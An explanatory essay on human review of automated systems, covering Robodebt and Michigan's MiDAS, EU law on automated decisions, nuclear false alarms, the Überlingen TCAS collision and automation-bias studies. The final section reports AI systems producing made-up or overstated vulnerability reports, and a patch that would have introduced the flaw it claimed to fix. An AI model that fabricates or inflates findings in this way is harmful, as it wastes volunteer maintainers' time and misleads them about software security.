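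The state then agreed to pay $20 million to about 3,000 people. A court approved the settlement in January 2024 (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024). The review had covered cases against 49,910 people, but an earlier ruling limited the class action to those from whom the agency first took money on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022). Separately, the agency had agreed in a federal case to keep the changes it had made since it stopped automatic fraud findings (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017).

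### Alerts and decisions

The same data and software can produce either an alert or a decision, and a simple way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if nobody acts. If a compliance officer ignores a discrepancy, nothing changes for the recipient, whereas a recipient who ignores a Robodebt letter owes money.

This makes the precision of the debts depend on how many people reply, and therefore on how many letters reach the right address. Suppose the software finds 1,000 discrepancies, of which 300 are real overpayments (both numbers are invented). Suppose also that 60% of people don't reply, whether or not they were overpaid, and that the department judges every reply correctly. It will then raise 600 debts against people who didn't reply, 420 of them false, and 120 true debts against people who did. Only 300 of the 720 debts, or 42%, are real. That share would be 100% if everyone replied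 and 30% if nobody did.

Errors also stay hidden when nobody disputes them. Officials running Robodebt measured success by the number of reviews they completed and the savings they achieved, so a false debt that nobody disputed counted as a saving. Undisputed cases hid errors in Michigan too, where appeals had resolved only 4,955 fraud cases. An official could have assumed that the other 62,784 were probably right because nobody had contested them. When the agency reviewed those cases, it reversed about 70%.

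To measure its real error rate, an agency should have its officers investigate a random sample of its findings, including the unanswered ones, as they would have before automation. A few hundred cases would have been enough to expose the errors in either system. In Australia, the department launched the online system without properly evaluating the pilot.

### Did automation pay?

The officials' argument for automation seemed reasonable. Overpayments cost taxpayers money, and officers who can investigate 20,000 files a year will leave hundreds of thousands untouched, while software can compare every record at almost no cost. Michigan officials said MiDAS was saving money, speeding up claims and rooting out fraud, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015).

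This is a good argument for automating the comparison, but not for automating the conclusion. Australia's Cabinet proposal expected A$1.1 billion in gross savings from 866,857 reviews, or about A$1,270 each. If a proper investigation cost A$300 a file (an invented figure), officers could have investigated every discrepancy for A$260 million and still left the government with most of the savings, provided the expected savings were real. The department could also have dropped any suspected debt too small to justify A$300 of checking. Cheap software makes small debts worth collecting if they are real, but the department could not tell which ones were real without an investigation.

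By the time the scheme reached full size, the government expected it to save A$4.7 billion, according to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*. The Royal Commission estimated that it actually saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million. The 2026 settlement, which came after that estimate, could roughly double the loss. The system was supposed to need hardly any staff, but the department had to bring in people to handle enquiries about it, which added to the cost.

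A Michigan state fund that collects penalties and interest from people accused of unemployment fraud grew from about $3 million in 2011 to $155 million in 2016. MiDAS started in 2013, so it can't account for all of this. The fund would grow whether the software was catching cheats or fining innocent people, so its growth didn't show that the software was accurate. By August 2017, the agency was refunding $20.8 million.

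There may also have been much less fraud than politicians implied. According to the Royal Commission's preface, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the evidence showed that welfare fraud was minuscule. If fraud is that rare, even a careful fraud detector would produce mostly false accusations.

### When is a score a decision? The European answer

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

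The three exceptions are fully automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, made with the person's explicit consent, or authorised by a law that protects the person's interests. For contracts and consent, the person must at least be able to give their side, contest the result and get a human to intervene. A European government could therefore pass a law with suitable safeguards that permits automatic debt notices, whereas Robodebt operated without such a law.

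An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having software produce a score and an employee sign the decision. The EU's Court of Justice closed much of this loophole in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to grant the loan. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the applicant could be left without an explanation of the score, since the bank could not give one and SCHUFA, which could, would not have to.

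On this reasoning, whether a person made the decision depends on how much the result relies on the software, even if an employee signed it. If Michigan's investigators had worked in Europe and had almost always followed MiDAS, a claimant could have argued that the flag was the decision. However, the court was ruling on credit scores, so a benefits case would have to extend its reasoning.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals with the person who is supposed to be in control. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. Article 14 says that developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can

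- understand what the system can and cannot do, and stay alert to automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their face or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

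These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that took effect in July, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as benefits and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The amendment did not change Article 22 of the GDPR, but the European Commission proposed changing that article in a separate bill in November 2025. That bill would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision.

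The AI Act might not have covered Robodebt. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, and dividing a salary by 26 is such a rule. Article 22 of the GDPR would not exclude it on that ground, because it applies to any automated processing of personal data. This seems the better approach, since a false debt does the same harm whether or not the software that produced it counts as AI.

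### What a reviewer needs

European data protection authorities say in their 2018 guidelines on Article 22 that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Robodebt's officers met neither requirement if the whistleblower was right that they could not consult evidence already on file.

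Giving officers enough time is just as important. At 20,000 notifications a week, spending five minutes on each file would take about 44 full-time officers. In five minutes, an officer could check the software's division but not whether the person had worked in the fortnights in question. If it took three hours to contact the recipient and get dates from the employer, the department would need 1,600 officers. An agency that can afford only 44 officers should send fewer notices, starting with the strongest cases, as the department did before 2015.

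If an officer can't decide, or a person doesn't answer a letter, the agency should also have to keep investigating or drop the case, and it should not collect money in the meantime. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that recovery stop while a person disputes a debt, unless the law expressly allows it to continue. That rule would have protected Bauserman's tax refund.

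The commission also recommended that agencies tell people when software is making decisions about them, give them a clear way to seek a review, and publish the rules so that independent experts can examine them. An expert who read "divide by the number of fortnights" could have found the flaw quickly, without seeing anyone's file.

Finally, somebody has to be able to act when the same error recurs across cases. A tribunal that cancels one averaged debt helps one person but does not stop the next 20,000 letters from going out. The commission proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. To be of much use, that body would need the power to suspend a rule once reviewers had overturned several cases for the same reason. Agencies would also have to send it every such reversal, including those they would prefer not to publish.

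## Overruling an automated warning: missile alarms and aircraft collision avoidance

Checking a welfare debt properly takes hours, but officers who watch for missiles have minutes to assess a warning, and pilots about to hit another aircraft have about half a minute to respond. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet officer correctly judged that his computer's missile warning was false. On 1 July 2002 a Russian crew over southern Germany acted against their collision avoidance system and hit another aircraft, and 71 people died.

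### Five missiles from Montana

Shortly after midnight, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow, where his job was to validate warnings from satellites that watched American missile fields. The Soviet Union already had radars around its borders, but they could detect warheads only above the horizon, which gave its leaders at most 15 minutes' warning. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), the satellites were supposed to extend this to perhaps 30 minutes and were added to the command system only that year.

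A siren sounded and a screen showed the word "launch". The system then reported four more launches, and the computer rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks before the system reported it.

The likely cause was sunlight. Forden and his co-authors calculate that the satellite, the Malmstrom missile base in Montana and the sun were in line at that moment. High clouds over the base could have reflected sunlight that looked like hot rocket exhaust to an infrared sensor. Twenty-eight checks on one satellite's signal are poor protection against this because they all depend on the same source, just as several seismometers in the Nevada case depended on one faulty link. The next year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a different angle,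 because sunlight was very unlikely to fool both at once.

Petrov had no second satellite, but he believed that the United States would only start a nuclear war with a massive strike, so an attack with five missiles made no sense to him. Given that belief, the small number of missiles made the alert much less likely to be true. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an attack that night was 1 in 1,000, and that the new system had a 1 in 100 chance of producing a false alarm like this one. If any attack would have looked like this, the alert had about a 9% chance of being true. If only one attack in 100 would have started with so few missiles, the chance was about 0.1%.

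He was much less sure than that, and thirty years later he put the odds at 50-50. Even so, the C/(C + L) rule gives some support to his decision. Confirming a false alert might have helped to start a nuclear war. If he had dismissed a true one, Soviet leaders would have lost some minutes of preparation, but their forces were designed to retaliate after an attack had landed. On those assumptions C is far larger than L, so an officer should confirm an alert only if he is well over 50% sure that it is real.

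Petrov could not launch anything, and he may not have been able to stop the alert either. The BBC article says he decided not to report the launches and telephoned army headquarters to report a malfunction. Forden and colleagues think the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically, because by his later account officers there seem to have been calling him for more information. If so, he added an assessment to an alert that his superiors already had. They probably would not have launched missiles on a satellite warning alone, since Soviet practice was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The popular claim that he personally prevented a nuclear war goes beyond the evidence, though he didn't know how his superiors would react, and no one knows how they would have reacted.

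Petrov kept silent for ten years, and much of the story rests on what he said after the Soviet Union collapsed. This includes his reasoning about the five missiles, which *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) traces to a 1999 report in The Washington Post. He also told the BBC that radar operators had seen no missiles. If he meant the border radars, their operators' reports were weak evidence at first, because they could not have seen missiles from Montana for the first quarter of an hour. Twenty-three minutes after the alarm, when nothing had landed, he knew he had been right.

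### A test scenario and a 46-cent chip

The American false alarms of the same period are better documented because Congress investigated them. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the US network relied on two different physical signals. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine, and radars then tracked the missile itself. A natural heat source that triggers a satellite warning will not usually produce a radar track.

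NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that analysed the data, held a telephone conference with the other command posts whenever a reading needed discussion. Higher-ranking people joined if the threat looked serious.

| Conferences, January 1979 to June 1980 | Number |
|---|---|
| Routine | 3,703 |
| To assess a possible threat to North America | 147 |
| With senior commanders | 4 |
| With the president | 0 |

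None of these was an attack, so the record doesn't show whether these officers would have recognised a real one. Hart and Goldwater similarly questioned whether the staff could have coped with an attack that came after a burst of stray data.

Two of the four senior conferences followed real events (a falling piece of rocket and a Soviet training launch), and the other two followed false warnings from NORAD's own computers.

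On 9 November 1979, data from a test scenario entered the live warning system, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the US government's auditors. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, says screens showed 1,400 incoming Soviet missiles. Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not on board. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) says that six minutes later, satellite data failed to confirm the attack.

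NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote to the Air Force's chief of staff that NORAD's inquiry could not reproduce the exact failure in tests. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it, although newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. The Air Force then spent $16 million on a separate test centre so that nobody would need to run tests on the live system.

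The second failure came from a safety feature, the messages that NORAD continually sent to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a 46-cent chip began to replace some of the zeros with twos.

At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft and told them to start the engines. Within minutes, officers at every command post had decided that the data were wrong. Data that came to the posts directly from the sensors showed no missiles. The numbers on the displays did not follow the pattern of an attack, and they differed between posts.

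The alert nevertheless lasted 33 minutes. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs it from declassified papers. NORAD gave an all-clear after three minutes and assessed the information as false after 15. Yet after 24 minutes the duty officer at the Pentagon escalated to a conference with senior commanders, which automatically triggered further preparations, and a flying command post took off in the Pacific. Hart and Goldwater accepted the explanation that he did this to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The paper calls that "way too generous", and it is hard to disagree. The officers had checklists for responding to an attack, but none for handling a warning they didn't believe.

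Three days later the fault came back while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. Engineers had added software to recognise the error, but the software did not detect it immediately, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to President Carter. SAC crews started their engines again.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people had correctly judged the data and prevented any irrevocable step. That is fair, but the officers could judge the data correctly only because they had a second source. NORAD had no display of what it was sending to the other posts, so it was denying an attack that its own equipment was reporting. It has since added such a display. SAC had told its duty officer to alert the bombers on any sign of attack. It changed his orders so that, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's data with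 the direct sensor data.

In 1979 or 1980, a false alarm of a Soviet missile attack nearly reached President Carter. According to a memoir by Robert Gates, later defence secretary, quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a call woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning with a report of 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when a third call told him that other warning systems had detected nothing. The archive dates the incident to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits the hour of the calls better.

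### How TCAS separates two aircraft

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a computer in each airliner that works independently of air traffic control. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. TCAS uses the replies to work out where each aircraft is and how fast it is approaching. Every second, it recalculates the time left until the two aircraft are closest.

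At cruising height, TCAS plays a recorded "traffic, traffic" about 48 seconds before the predicted closest approach, and the crew should look for the other aircraft. At about 35 seconds it gives an order, such as "climb, climb". Its calculations allow the pilot five seconds to start obeying. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems co-ordinate by radio so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

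*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, describes an encounter between two aircraft at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, on Lake Constance. One was a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots, and the other was a Tupolev 154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people. The Boeing was reporting an altitude a few dozen feet lower, so TCAS instructed its crew to descend and the Tupolev's to climb, which would keep their paths from crossing.

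A control centre in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. One of its two night controllers had gone to rest, a practice the company had tolerated for years. The other was working at two screens and busy with a late arrival at a nearby airport.

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 128 | A conflict alert goes off at the control centre in Karlsruhe, where staff then try 11 times to phone Zurich |
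| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The Zurich controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb; both start to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction and wrongly says the other aircraft is on the Tupolev's right |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller is talking to another aircraft and does not hear |
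| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot had no official role on that flight and was sitting behind the pilots. He noticed the contradiction within three seconds and said that the TCAS order was to climb. The instructor, who was in command, replied that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot questioned this, and eight seconds before the collision he said again that the order was to climb.

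Neither instruction was dangerous by itself. The figures below are rough estimates of how far apart in height the aircraft would have been if each crew had followed TCAS, followed the controller or, in the Boeing's case, had no TCAS order to follow. They are based on the recorded descent rates and the climb that TCAS ordered.

| | Tupolev climbs, as TCAS ordered | Tupolev descends, as the controller ordered |
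|---|---|---|
| Boeing descends, as TCAS ordered | about 1,400 feet | collision |
| Boeing stays level | about 700 feet | about 1,000 feet |

The controller's plan would have worked if the Boeing had stayed where he thought it was. His screen did not show its descent until eight seconds before the collision, because the radar picture updated only every 12 seconds and an earlier change was too small to stand out. The Tupolev's crew could see the other aircraft's lights, but pilots cannot judge another aircraft's altitude from its lights at night.

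TCAS could in principle have reversed its orders, but to avoid frequent reversals, its designers allowed one only if the aircraft being told to climb was already more than 100 feet above the other. These two aircraft descended at almost the same altitude, so they never met that condition.

### Why every crew now has to obey

The Tupolev's crew was working under unclear rules. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets international aviation standards, told pilots in one document not to manoeuvre against a TCAS order. Another document allowed them to exercise their "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS but also described the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision. Russia did not require TCAS on domestic flights, and the crew had never practised with it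 in a simulator. The Boeing's crew had done so a few days or months earlier.

The danger was also known. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets carrying 677 people narrowly missed each other after a controller's instruction conflicted with a TCAS order in the same way.

BFU concluded that TCAS makes sense only if crews everywhere follow it. ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003, and pilots must now follow a TCAS order even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. According to Code7700, a training site for pilots, this was already normal practice in the United States. A later version of the TCAS software made reversals easier when two aircraft are moving in the same direction.

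From 2009, starting with the A380, Airbus offered an autopilot that flies the TCAS order itself. This removes the delay before a startled pilot reacts and avoids unnecessarily violent manoeuvres. The crew can still disconnect it. After 71 deaths, aviation made obeying TCAS the default and kept the override for emergencies, rather than giving people more power to overrule the system.

### Why Petrov was right to doubt and the crew was not

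The simplest difference between these cases is what information people had that the computer lacked. American officers could look at sensor data that had not passed through the faulty chip, and Petrov knew something about how wars start. The Tupolev's crew had a controller whose information was older than the computer's. The BFU wrote that a pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

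Waiting also helped Petrov make a better decision, because each minute without a radar track or an explosion was further evidence that the alarm was false. The Tupolev's crew, however, lost height they needed while they discussed the problem.

A third consideration is whether a wrong response can be undone. SAC's crews could shut down their engines, and Hart and Goldwater called sending them out "a prudent step" because bombers on the ground would have only minutes to escape. A false alert at that stage did little harm, but this assumes that Soviet officers either did not notice the preparations or saw them as reversible. Journalists asked the Pentagon whether those officers might see the preparations on their own screens and respond in kind, and an official could only say that he hoped the Soviets had equally good safeguards. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same false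 alarms could have ended much worse during a crisis.

Unlike the missile warnings, TCAS keeps two crews apart by giving them opposite orders. A missile officer can be right or wrong to doubt a warning regardless of how anyone else responds to it, but a pilot who overrules TCAS can make the other crew's good instruction fatal. Even a pilot with slightly better judgement than the computer should therefore usually obey, because the other crew cannot know about that judgement.

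### How often people override well

Two incidents cannot show how good people usually are at overruling automated warnings. The best evidence from real decisions comes from American courts, where judges often see an algorithm's recommendation when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large city where judges could override the recommendation.

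This is hard to measure because nobody can observe whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have misbehaved if released. But cases reached judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use outcomes under lenient judges to help estimate what would have happened to people the strict judges detained. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and seemed to make more use of relevant information it didn't have and to react less to dramatic details.

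The study covered one city and one kind of decision. It also measured overrides against misconduct before trial, and a judge might reasonably care about other things, such as how serious the possible crime is. Still, giving every judge the same power to override mostly added errors.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The loss was modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Combining them improved results where people outperformed the AI, but made results worse where the AI outperformed people. Losses were concentrated in tasks that involved deciding between options, as an override does.

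A likely reason is that people have to recognize when the machine is wrong, which is hard if they are worse at the task than it is. However, most of the experiments used short, repeated tasks with moderate error rates. An average over such tasks is weak evidence about rare and absurd failures, such as a display of 2,020 missiles that no sensor detects.

Experience helps less than one would hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

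| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

When the advice was bad, the experts resisted it about twice as often as the beginners but still got more than half of the cases wrong. Error rates in a clinic could be quite different, because the readers knew they were in an experiment and the grading scale makes fine distinctions that matter less than whether a patient has cancer.

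Training in the limits of AI isn't a full remedy either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. They randomly gave the doctors either sound advice from a chatbot or advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases. Diagnostic scores were 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. The exact gap is uncertain because the study was small and used only six written cases, but the doctors often followed the chatbot even though they were free to ignore it.

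The results from breast screening in practice are much better. Eisemann and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 463,094 women in Germany. Radiologists who used AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and did not call back more women for further tests. The system included an alert in the sense used here, which prompted a second look when a radiologist judged an image normal but the software rated it highly suspicious.

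That alert appeared 3,959 times. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, and 204 of those women had cancer. The alert's precision was at least 5%, and the radiologists raised it to 19% by dismissing most of the alerts. Their review added value, since nobody would want to recall all 3,959 women. But the radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the women screened with it may have differed from those screened without it, and the figures don't show how many cancers were among the 2,882 alerts they dismissed.

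MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, avoids the first problem. Its final results, published by Gommers and colleagues in 2026, cover more than 100,000 women. Screening with AI support found 81% of cancers, compared with 74% for the usual reading by two radiologists, and the false-positive rates were nearly the same. The trial tested the whole system, including software that decided which images needed a second reader, so it didn't separately measure the quality of individual overrides. Its results show that radiologists can have the final say without losing the software's advantage.

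### What a usable override needs

The person must have the authority to act on what they see. Staff in Karlsruhe had two minutes' warning of the collision, but the rules required them to go through Zurich before acting on aircraft outside their area, and they could not reach Zurich. The BFU thought a general call on the emergency frequency would probably have confused everyone and saved nobody, so wider authority might not have helped that night. Authority was unclear in a different way in June 1980, when NORAD could declare the data false but other command posts continued with their own procedures. An override has to end the response everywhere, which also did not happen when the gun alert in Baltimore County was cancelled.

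A person also needs enough time to judge the warning, counted from when they understand the problem. The Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds after the order to climb, and TCAS allowed five of those for a reaction. Nobody can weigh two conflicting instructions in five seconds, so ICAO had to decide in advance which one pilots should follow. Where a few minutes are available, an organisation can require one specific comparison before anyone acts, as SAC did after 1980.

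Organisations most often overlook reviewers' need for information beyond the machine's output. Without it, reviewers can do little except agree or guess, and their overrides mostly add random error. The judges who outperformed the algorithm seemed to have relevant information that it lacked, and the officers who recognised the false attack warning had a separate feed from the sensors. European law requires that people overseeing high-risk AI be able to disregard its output, but the law can't give them better information for making that decision.

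Practice is harder to provide when real events are rare. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined four centres in Poland that had introduced software to spot growths in the bowel. When doctors worked without the software, they found growths in 22% of examinations, down from 28% before it was introduced. Patients and workloads may have changed too, so the software may not explain all of the drop. But a person who is supposed to catch a machine's errors needs to keep doing the task without it. They also need drills that include false alerts as well as real ones, because staff who rehearse only attacks will learn to follow the attack checklist.

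Finally, people need to be able to override an alert without being punished for it. Petrov said that if he had passed the alert on, "nobody would have said a word against it". He overrode it and was reprimanded, officially for mistakes in the logbook, though he believed that investigators wanted to blame him for the faults of a system rushed into service. An officer who learned from his case would report the next alert and let somebody else decide. People who approve an AI agent's actions have a similar incentive to approve them if they are held responsible for every delay but not for what they approve. Aviation has handled this better. When a pilot leaves an assigned altitude on a TCAS order, the controller stops being responsible for keeping that aircraft apart from others until the conflict is over, so neither has to choose between the safe action and the one that is easier to defend.

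## Software flaws found by AI and reported to maintainers

Warnings about flaws in free software often go to volunteers, whereas aircraft collision warnings go to pilots whom airlines train and pay. The volunteers now get far more warnings because AI systems have become good at searching code. Each warning can take hours to check, though the sender may have spent only minutes on it.

### From a search to a repair

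A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to harm the people who run a program, for instance by stealing their data or taking over their computer. To look for one, someone gives an AI system the program's source code. The system picks out places where something could go wrong and, in better set-ups, runs the program to test whether they are real flaws. It then writes a report, which goes to the program's maintainers, the people who look after the code.

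The maintainers decide whether the report describes a vulnerability, an ordinary bug or nothing wrong. If it is a vulnerability, they judge how severe it is, write a fix, release a new version and publish the flaw under a CVE number, its identifier in an international catalogue. Because the maintainers receive the alert, the sender would have to do any review before delivery.

Better reports don't necessarily mean less work. In the example below, three maintainers each spend an hour on every report, which is an invented figure. The numbers of reports and the shares confirmed are close to curl's in mid-2025 and spring 2026. curl is a free tool for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated 30 billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, regularly publishes figures on the reports it gets.

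| | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per week | 2 | 8 |
| Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | 5% | 15% |
| Hours of checking per week | 6 | 24 |
| Hours of checking per confirmed vulnerability | 60 | 20 |
| Vulnerabilities to repair | one every ten weeks | more than one a week |

Precision triples, but the maintainers spend four times as long checking reports and then have twelve times as many vulnerabilities to repair. If the sender of a false report spent five minutes on it, the maintainers spend three hours on it, 36 times as long.

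### The end of curl's bug bounty

From April 2019, curl offered a bug bounty, a reward for each real vulnerability reported. The programme uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000, according to Stenberg (2026) in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. The share of reports that turned out to be vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025.

Many of the false reports sounded plausible and took a long time to disprove. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, estimated that about 20% of that year's submissions were "AI slop", his term for reports that an AI had plainly made up. About 5% were genuine, and the remaining three quarters or so were neither genuine nor obvious slop. He suspected that AI had misled many of those senders too. A ban on recognisably AI-generated reports would therefore have removed only about a fifth of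 submissions.

Curl's bounty gave people a reason to send weak reports. It paid about $1,150 per confirmed vulnerability on average, so even a report with a 1% chance of being right was worth about $11 to the sender, who lost almost nothing if it was wrong. Stenberg thought money was a large part of the problem, and curl stopped paying bounties on 31 January 2026. He rejected charging a fee per report because handling payments from many countries would create more work and the fee would deter some people with genuine findings.

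The evidence on whether bounties increase the number of reports is mixed. Like curl, the free software projects Ruby, Node and Rails paid bounties, but their report volumes stayed flat or fell slightly over the same year. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, says he doesn't know why curl was affected more.

### Fewer false reports, more work

The made-up reports disappeared, but the total number of reports rose. By April 2026 the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities was back to about 15% or 16%, according to *High-Quality Chaos*, daily.dev's summary of one of Stenberg's posts. Stenberg (2026) reported in *The pressure* that by late May curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

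Stenberg said in Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* that better tools were the main reason for the improvement, and maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js described the same change. Ending the bounty therefore probably doesn't explain it. Nearly every report to curl now involves AI, so knowing that AI was used no longer helps much in judging whether a report is true.

Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, almost as many as its bounty programme had produced in nearly seven years. Most were minor. He complains that the reports are far too long, and that AI systems try combinations of options that nobody is likely to use, then call any unexpected result a vulnerability. curl can't dismiss the minor vulnerabilities, because if it refuses a CVE number for a real one, the reporter can appeal and somebody else will issue the number.

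One way the curl maintainers tried to cope was to refuse all vulnerability reports for a month in July 2026, although the CVE rules require an answer to some critical reports within 72 hours. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, writes that the team recovered its energy and no emergency arose, but that nobody yet knows whether attackers gained from the pause. The lack of an emergency is weak evidence that the pause was safe, since an attacker who had found a flaw would have had no reason to announce it.

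On 26 October, the curl project began asking people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that outsiders could help to assess and fix them. Reports of more serious flaws still go through a private channel. Attackers can read the public reports too, and Stenberg accepts that this will give them slightly longer to exploit a flaw before the fix reaches everyone. For minor flaws, that seems a reasonable risk to take to keep the maintainers from giving up.

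### Evidence that comes with the report

A flaw report can be easier to check than most other alerts discussed here, because it may include evidence that anyone can test. The most useful evidence is a reproducer, an input or short script that makes the program fail every time. Maintainers who run it and see the failure know the fault exists, whether a person or an AI found it.

A memory-error checker such as AddressSanitizer can then identify the fault. A developer uses it to build a copy of the program that checks every use of memory. This copy stops as soon as it accesses memory it has already freed or reads past the end of the space set aside for its data. An ordinary copy might keep running for a while and fail somewhere else, or not visibly fail at all.

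The report may also propose a patch, a small code change meant to repair the fault. If the reproducer no longer triggers the fault after the change and the program's existing tests still pass, the patch has probably dealt with the cause. Software can run all of these checks. The curl project already runs about 200 automated jobs to test each proposed code change before a person spends any time on it, which is why Stenberg had much less trouble with bad code changes than with bad reports.

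Stenberg says that writing a reproducer used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work, but with AI it now takes a prompt or two. Several questions remain even when a report includes a reproducer.

One question is whether the reported fault occurs in the software people actually use. In October 2026, people posted screenshots of apparent attacks on PHP, the programming language behind most websites. Volker Dusch, a security engineer at the PHP Foundation, found that several of the attacks worked only on a specially modified copy of PHP and had no effect on the standard version (Barnes, 2026, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*).

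Another question is whether an attacker could reach the fault. A program may crash when its own user gives it an absurd setting, but that doesn't help anyone else break in. PHP's security team wants to know what input an attacker controls, in what kind of application, and what the attacker would gain. According to Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, reporters neglect this part of the report most often, although it determines how severe the flaw is.

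The report may also be a duplicate. Two people can find different ways to trigger the same fault, each with a working reproducer. Only someone who knows what else is in the queue can tell that one fix will resolve both reports.

A proposed patch can be harmful. One report to curl in November was based on a complete misunderstanding of the code. Its patch would have replaced the correct version with one that introduced the vulnerability described in the report.

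### Forty-five findings in one email

That report was part of a batch from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service that uses AI to search important free software for flaws. On 5 November curl received an automated email disclosing 45 vulnerabilities, with reproducers and, in many cases, patches. The maintainers spent several days assessing them.

| curl's verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
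| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

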